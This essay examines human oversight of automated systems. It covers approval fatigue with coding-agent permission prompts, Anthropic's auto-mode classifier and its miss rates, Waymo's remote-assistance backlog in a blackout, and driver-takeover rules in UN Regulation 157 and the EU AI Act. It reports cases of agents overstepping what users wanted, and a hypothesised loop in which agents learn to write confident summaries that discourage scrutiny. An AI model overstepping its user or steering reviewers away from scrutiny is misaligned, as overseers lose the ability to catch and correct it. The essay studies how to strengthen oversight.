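When Claude Code does ask, users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gave an earlier figure of 93%. The company suggests that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this, for the same reason that hospital override rates can't. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and two developers each approve 97%. A careful developer might reject the five dangerous requests and 25 that were merely unhelpful. A careless one might reject 30 at random, which would stop an average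 of only 0.15 dangerous ones.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. However, they often reject a plan to ask for changes, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure attention either.

The 97% also covers only the requests that still reach a person. Allow-rules filter out many routine commands, so the remaining requests should be riskier on average. Bypass mode removes whole sessions, perhaps those of the developers least inclined to review anything.

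Surveys of developers provide more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards would not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved without close review more often than others. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, an explanation that a survey at one point in time can't rule out.

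Some people also answered the survey itself carelessly. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 of the 583 submissions because people had finished implausibly fast.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely developers checked an agent's requests before approving them depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A rejection can also be ambiguous, because the developer may object to one command or to the agent's whole approach.

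Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't give the developer enough information to decide sensibly. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without individual approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about an agent that behaved well.

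### One dangerous command for each tester

Approval logs don't record which requests should have been refused, so Anthropic ran a coding study with dangerous requests planted in it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier used in auto mode.

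The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

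Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked without reading from the start may have got through more prompts and so made up more of the later group.

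Fatigue within a session can explain only part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, and about 95% later. Breaks might have prevented that increase, but something other than fatigue made the early approval rate so high.

Developers may miss dangerous commands because they don't expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats, a much smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, and players knew they had to find them. The players chose to take part and saw different commands from the testers, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous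 command when they are looking for one. Suspicion also led some players to block many safe commands. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects and approving a bad command in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. A developer with access to a company's live database might read requests more closely. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

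Anthropic was also assessing its own product in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The experiment doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053.

According to the company's March account, an earlier version of the classifier needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any overstepping that nobody noticed.

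Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity the company tested.

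This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead, because the share that are seriously harmful depends on how many other sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has 63 seriously harmful sessions out of 100,000, and the safety systems flag all of them. If those systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the harmful share is 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic could determine whether one mode is safer by randomly assigning willing users to one or the other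 and counting harm across all their sessions.

The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, fully accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode protects against hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

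The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests when nearly all the others are harmless, but its exact percentages are much less certain to apply to developers working on their own code.

### Why asking about everything can be less safe

It seems natural to respond to a dangerous agent by asking the developer about more of its actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to explain how this can backfire. A guard gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer, whose reliability depends on the number of requests $\ell$ already handled:

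$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, and then $r$ falls by two percentage points with each further request. It is 50% after 50 requests and reaches its floor of 20% after 65.

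Dangerous actions can get through if the guard sends too few requests for review, because some then run unreviewed, or too many, because the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous one arrives. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The guard is good but imperfect at picking out the risky actions, and the dangerous requests are spread evenly among those it sends.

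| Guard asks about | Dangerous actions among these | Reviewer stops | Get through, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 riskiest | 3 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| The 30 riskiest | 8 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Asking about everything lets through twice as many dangerous actions as asking about 30. The same formula shows when one more request is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that the extra action is dangerous, and $D$ the number of dangerous requests that will arrive later while the reviewer's reliability is falling. Asking is worthwhile if

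$$p \times r(\ell) \;>\; 0.02 \times D$$

The left side is the expected number of dangerous actions the extra request stops, and the right side is the number the reviewer will miss later because of it. If two dangerous requests are still to come, the agent should ask a fresh reviewer about the extra action only if it has more than a 4% chance of being dangerous, and most routine commands are far below that.

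Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. The results give the share of dangerous actions that went ahead.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to ask about | Dangerous actions getting through at that share | Getting through if the guard asks about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

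The safest policy still asks about most of these actions, because the guard is poor at judging difficult ones and two thirds of them are dangerous by Turan's definition. On ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare, the best policy would probably ask about a much smaller share.

The study used a formula in place of a human reviewer. Turan labelled the actions by hand, and a language model scored most of the unclear cases. The paper acknowledges that its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The labels are also debatable, because three language-model personas, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The pragmatic persona rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe.

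The policy also depends on the penalty for each mistake. Turan assigns 1 to a needless request, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should never run. With those penalties, asking about almost everything was the best policy when the reviewer never tired, but fatigue makes it better to ask selectively.

Anthropic's experiment offers a rough check on Turan's assumptions with real people. Testers' performance fell as requests accumulated, but even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, less than the 20% that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. For people like these, cutting the number of requests in a session would help only a little, unless it also made them take each one more seriously.

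Turan's formula counts every request equally, whether or not it was worth making. If people stop reading requests because they so rarely matter, as some doctors seem to with allergy warnings, removing the harmless ones might make the rest more credible as well as less tiring. Nobody has yet measured how large either effect is with coding agents.

### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode takes most decisions away from the developer. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to more users. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without a check. For other actions, such as most shell commands, the classifier examines the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

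In the March version, a quick first check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check reviewed the blocked actions and cut that rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overstepping that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's system stops and asks the human. If the agent is running without a screen for asking, the session ends, which is safer than guessing what the absent developer would have said.

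The developer, however, hears only about actions that the classifier blocked. Human fallback can therefore recover useful work that was blocked by mistake, but it does little about actions the classifier wrongly allows, like the 116 in the experiment, because no person sees them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not intend the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier is inferring the user's answer to one question from their answer to a related one, which fails when the two questions differ in a way that matters. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

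Users can also write their own policies in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. User-written policies blocked less overreach than either approving each action or automated review. When people were asked about overreaching actions, they approved most of them. Writing rules in advance spares users the prompts, but users may not foresee what an agent will try.

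### Fewer requests that explain more

If developers approve bad requests because they can't tell what will happen, a more informative approval prompt should help. Most current prompts for commands show little more than the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which more context is essential. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request seems fine, but the agent had filled that file with raw invoice data several steps earlier, and nothing in the request shows this.

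The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They compared four ways of presenting the requests, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
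| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted reduction compared with the full log was 7.9 points, with an uncertainty range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have had no effect. It made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

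The better prompt took twice as long to answer as the short one. For a developer with 100 requests a day, that is about 55 minutes instead of 27. Better explanations are therefore practical only if the agent makes fewer requests, and an impatient developer might not read them. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may become the main problem when unsafe requests are rare, as they would be at work.

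They also tested an automatic gate that blocked actions if its record showed they were forbidden or if the record was incomplete. For one agent, the gate cut runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. They suggest that the gate should block clear violations and send incomplete cases to a person, with an explanation of what is missing. This would direct human attention to cases the system flags as uncertain, but like auto mode's fallback, it wouldn't help when the system makes a wrong decision without flagging any uncertainty.

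### Approving the plan or the finished work

Developers could also make a few large decisions instead of many small ones. Some agents, including Devin, ask for approval of a whole plan. A plan explains what the agent is trying to achieve, which a bare command rarely does. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people consider the plans.

A developer who has approved a plan may assume that the agent will follow it, but agents revise their plans when something goes wrong, and even an unchanged plan doesn't show the exact commands. Plan approval works best when the harness prompts the developer again before the agent leaves the agreed scope.

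Reviewing the finished work avoids this uncertainty, but it may come too late. Zhong and colleagues try to solve that with YoloFS, a system that holds every change to the computer's files in a separate area until the developer accepts or discards it. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. The developer has to give permission in advance mainly for actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret.

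In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it and needed less input from the user. The system protects only files, so it can't undo a message that an agent has already sent.

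A final review can also be too large to do properly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. In a biology laboratory they studied, an agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies but used one fly to represent them all. By luck, its answer was close enough to pass, so only someone who checked how the agent had worked could find the mistake.

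People may prefer something in between. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Jieyu Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. Wu surveyed developers about what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, and in more than half of the responses, they wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Both studies measured preferences, and it is still unclear which arrangement catches the most mistakes.

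### Keeping the overseer able to judge

All these designs still need a competent person at some point. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them, because developers get less practice at writing and checking code, lose track of what the agent is doing and start to trust fluent explanations. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

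The paper also warns of a possible feedback loop, though it doesn't show that it has happened. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The approvals would then be altered responses in the training data, and adding more of them would make the problem worse.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend deliberate friction, such as asking developers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it. To check whether developers are still paying attention, employers could plant errors and count how many the developers catch.

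Planted errors, which Anthropic's experiment used, are especially useful because they provide information that approval logs lack. Developers who expect occasional tests may also look harder at every request, as players did in the browser game. But tests use up some of the attention they measure. The paper adds that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge performance.

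People may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise a series of actions as they happen. Explanations help, as Hossain's results suggest, but better ones may not solve the problem. A reader has to be alert enough to question them, and a persuasive explanation of a bad action can make matters worse.

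A third objection is that better-trained models will make close oversight unnecessary. The paper argues that such training often relies on human approval, which is unreliable for the reasons it describes. This is a good argument against training on unchecked approvals, but it is less persuasive against automated review in general, since developers can test a classifier on commands they already know to be dangerous.

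The case for protecting skill and attention is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, studies of AI chatbots and users' own accounts. The paper doesn't test its remedies on people who supervise coding agents. Anthropic's experiment covers single sessions, so it can't show whether months of use weaken a developer's judgement.

Many of the remedies also assume an employer with several people to share the work. A developer working alone is both the agent's user and its only overseer, and wants the task finished. Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm, a precaution that would still work for a lone developer.

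## Cars that ask a human and get no answer in time

A driverless car that stops to wait for a human's answer may be blocking a junction, whereas a coding agent can wait overnight for its developer without getting in anyone's way. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, could not answer its cars' questions fast enough.

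### The San Francisco blackout

When a self-driving Waymo car is unsure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, an employee who gives advice but doesn't steer. When a traffic light is out, the cars follow the rule for a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then crosses in turn, but sometimes a car also asks an assistant to confirm before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages.

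The outage began at 1:09 pm with a fire at a substation. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that it peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. At first the cars mostly handled the blackout. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that as the blackout went on into the evening, cars sent more and more requests, answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were at junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, almost five hours after the outage began.

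Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the state regulator, it also reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Just over 800 cars entered the outage zone, an average of about two stops per car.

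The 7,000 crossings are a poor measure of success because they may include crossings by cars that first blocked the junction for several minutes. If all the long stops happened at dark signals, there was one long stop for every four or five crossings.

A two-minute stop and an hour-long one also count the same in the public figures. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, which at first withheld even the number of stops, considered it a trade secret. At the March hearing, Waymo still declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

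Waymo had told the regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. SFCTA's account of the hearing lists at least three such cars. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff had trouble reporting such problems. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie, by contrast, reached a Waymo executive almost immediately. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests that had delayed answers to the cars. The overload therefore also delayed calls from people who could have told the company which cars to move first.

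### Why average staffing misleads

In February 2026, two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, which may be enough if cars seldom need help and need it at different times.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 800 cars has a 2.5% chance of asking for help in any given minute. The staff then receive 20 requests a minute on average. How much this varies depends on the correlation $\rho$ between any two cars' requests. With $N$ cars, each with a chance $p$ of asking, the standard deviation is

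$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]}$$

If the cars' needs are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is 4.4 requests, so a team that can answer 50 a minute will almost never fall behind. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation is 28, and a minute with more than 50 requests is no longer unusual. The average is 20 in both cases, so a manager who staffs for the average plus a little slack would see no difference between the two fleets until many cars asked at once. A blackout is an extreme case because it makes every car in the area more likely to ask at the same time.

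A second invented example shows how quickly delays build up. The staff can answer 50 requests a minute, and a blackout raises the number arriving to 70. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting, even though the staff have worked at full capacity and answered 1,500. At 50 answers a minute, a car that asks now will wait 12 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 40 a minute, the staff will need another hour to clear the backlog.

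The queue can grow this long only if the fleet is large, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If 800 cars send 70 requests a minute when all of them are moving, the queue levels off at about 230 cars. The other 570 send about 50 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. But more than a quarter of the fleet is standing still, and each stopped car waits four to five minutes for an answer.

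The order in which staff answer matters too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from that day were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line gets its answer last, the cars behind it are stuck until then, even if staff have already answered them. Waymo told the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage.

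Before Waymo gave its explanation, several experts suspected a different cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that they thought the blackout had cut mobile phone service, and with it the link to remote staff. Smith also suggested that assistants might have replied but the cars had rejected their advice. The evidence for a backlog comes mainly from Waymo itself, although a complete loss of contact would be hard to reconcile with the number of cars that eventually drove on.

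A late answer in this case was a sign that the staff were busy and gave almost no information about the junction. Waymo's earlier experience was misleading for a related reason. The checks had worked in small outages, when the queue was short, but those outages provided no evidence about how they would work in a large one.

### When stopping is safe

For a single car on a quiet road, stopping to wait for advice is sensible. If another vehicle comes along every two minutes, six arrive during a 12-minute wait, and most can drive round the stopped car. On a single-lane approach to a junction, where ten vehicles arrive every minute, the same wait holds up 120. Those may include an ambulance, or other robotaxis that may then need help themselves.

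Stopping therefore gets more dangerous as more cars do it, and a car that assesses only its own surroundings will not account for this. The hospital alert that blocked a drug order until a doctor phoned the pharmacy had a similar flaw, because leaving the order blocked harmed some patients.

A car that gets no answer could also pull out of the traffic and park, turn away from the affected area, or cross after a set time as it would at any four-way stop. Each option carries some risk. Crossing without confirmation could cause a collision at a busy junction where other drivers ignore the four-way-stop rule. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could manage many junctions without working traffic lights alone, but don't show how often a human assistant's answer prevented a mistake.

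Smith has pressed for a minimum standard for where a car may stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In the usual classification of automated driving, a level 4 car reaches that state without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. On that view, the car's safety depends partly on the remote assistant, and the company has to be able to supply one.

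### A failure of management?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem during the blackout was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the blackout did not appear to have exposed a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble.

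Waymo told the hearing that it waited because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic. The first reason doesn't explain the whole delay, since a company can refuse new bookings while its cars finish their current trips. The second is more understandable, but a forecast that power will soon return is a weak reason to keep sending cars into a growing queue.

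Koopman is right that Waymo could have prevented much of the disruption without changing its software. But there would have been no queue if engineers hadn't decided that a car should ask about some dark junctions and stand still until it got an answer. Waymo has since changed both its procedures and its software.

The main change is that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Cars that come to a dark traffic light then needn't contact an assistant. Like asking a developer about only the riskiest commands, this saves human attention for the questions that need it. It is also cheaper than hiring enough people for the worst day, most of whom would have little to do on other days. The drawback is that a mistaken message affects every car that receives it, instead of the single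 car an assistant's mistake would affect.

Waymo also promised better training for emergency crews and the people who answer its hotline. At the hearing, speakers discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars.

These measures are aimed mostly at another blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Koopman said regulators should demand some proof that the companies could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, 2025). An earthquake might damage phone networks as well as traffic lights, so a message to the fleet might not arrive. Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, which would test their staff and communications as well as their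 cars.

Later events had other causes. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), and it paused service at around 11 am. That is closer to what Koopman had recommended, although at least two cars still stalled in the street.

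### A rule written for a driver who may not respond

Some privately owned cars can also drive themselves for long stretches, but they rely on the person in the driver's seat instead of remote staff. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When a system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it has to ask the driver to take over, and the regulation sets out what must happen if the driver doesn't.

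| Time since the request | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual signal and add a sound or a physical warning such as vibration; shut off films or other entertainment on the car's own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning, which must now include a physical one if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
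| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights, aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stop in the least risky place it can reach |
| After stopping | Switch itself off and leave the car where it is until a person acts |

The system keeps driving during the first ten seconds. It is allowed to slow down, but normally not to stop. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the system can begin the manoeuvre immediately. The least risky place to stop could be a hard shoulder. A system that can't change lanes has to stop in its own lane, so the regulation limits it to 60 km/h.

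These times also determine how early the system has to ask. If it waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² from a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car travels

$$10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

metres before it stops. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, that is 361 metres of waiting and 163 metres of braking, about 524 metres in all. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At full speed the system therefore has to ask more than half a kilometre ahead.

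The regulation also requires the system to check that a driver is available before it needs one. It must look for at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it asks the driver to take over. It also asks the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the seat belt.

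A driver who takes hold of the wheel without steering or braking has not yet taken over. The system must first confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking.

These requirements took effect on 4 January 2023. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the regulations that the UN's vehicle forum might modify in June 2026, so the exact times may have changed.

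Many Waymo cars share a small pool of people, whereas under Regulation 157 each car has its own driver, so one driver's slow response doesn't delay anyone else's. Even so, sudden fog could prompt hundreds of cars to ask their drivers to take over at once, and those whose drivers didn't respond might all stop on the same stretch of motorway.

The UN's newer rules for driverless cars specify less. The forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the rules specify when a car must reach a stopped, lower-risk state but not how or where. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. In April, a proposal from the engineering body SAE, listed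 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), pointed out that the draft did not require companies to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place. Without that requirement, a regulator might not learn about many of the kinds of stops that mattered most in San Francisco.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people take back control in a driving simulator when nothing urgent was happening. Those who had only been monitoring the car typically took about 4.5 seconds, and those who had been reading took about 6. Times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, so a car that began a manoeuvre after ten seconds would have done so before the slowest drivers took control. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, most of which used urgent requests, drivers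 took about three seconds on average.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a larger review that combined 129 studies, supports some of the regulation's details. Drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and more slowly when they had been using a hand-held device. Regulation 157 requires the car to shut off entertainment on its own screens, but the car can't do this on a driver's hand-held phone.

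A driver who has taken the wheel may also not be ready to drive. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that people in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. A driver who responds in three seconds would satisfy a rule about response times but might still be driving badly half a minute later. The regulation's gaze check detects a driver who isn't looking, but not one who is looking and hasn't yet understood the traffic.

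Real drivers may be slower than these averages suggest. Volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen and are unlikely to be asleep, and an average response time leaves out anyone who never responds. The regulation sensibly doesn't depend on every driver meeting the deadline. If a driver takes 26 seconds to respond, the car will already be stopping or have stopped.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

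Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a much broader rule about human oversight. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures suited to the risk. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

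Article 14 sets no general deadline, escalation step or fallback for when the overseer doesn't answer. Even the safe halt depends on a person noticing a problem and pressing the button. The article addresses inattentive overseers more than absent ones, since it mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

It makes one partial exception, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so no action can be taken if they don't answer. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

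This default suits identification, because leaving a person alone is usually safer than acting on a false match. It would be a poor general rule, because a hospital system could do harm by withholding a warning until somebody confirmed it, just as Waymo's cars did harm by waiting. A law that covers recruitment, medical devices and border control can't sensibly set one ten-second timetable for all of them, but it could require every provider to state how long the system will wait and what it will do if nobody answers. The Act's articles on risk management and robustness may lead some providers to do this anyway, since an overworked overseer is a foreseeable risk and the Act mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust.

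Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates separately, though lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. It doesn't yet apply to other AI systems either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how they are used, for example in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

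## People who train an agent with reward and punishment buttons

People who train an agent by rewarding and punishing it can stay silent as often as they like, because the agent carries on with its next action. Early training methods either ignored silence or counted it as a score of zero. In 2014, Robert Loftin and colleagues published a model of when trainers stay silent and used it to learn from the silences.

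### A dog, some rats and two buttons

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session after deciding that the dog had learned the task or never would. The software did not have the locations of the 12 points, so the trainer had to teach the right direction for each one separately.

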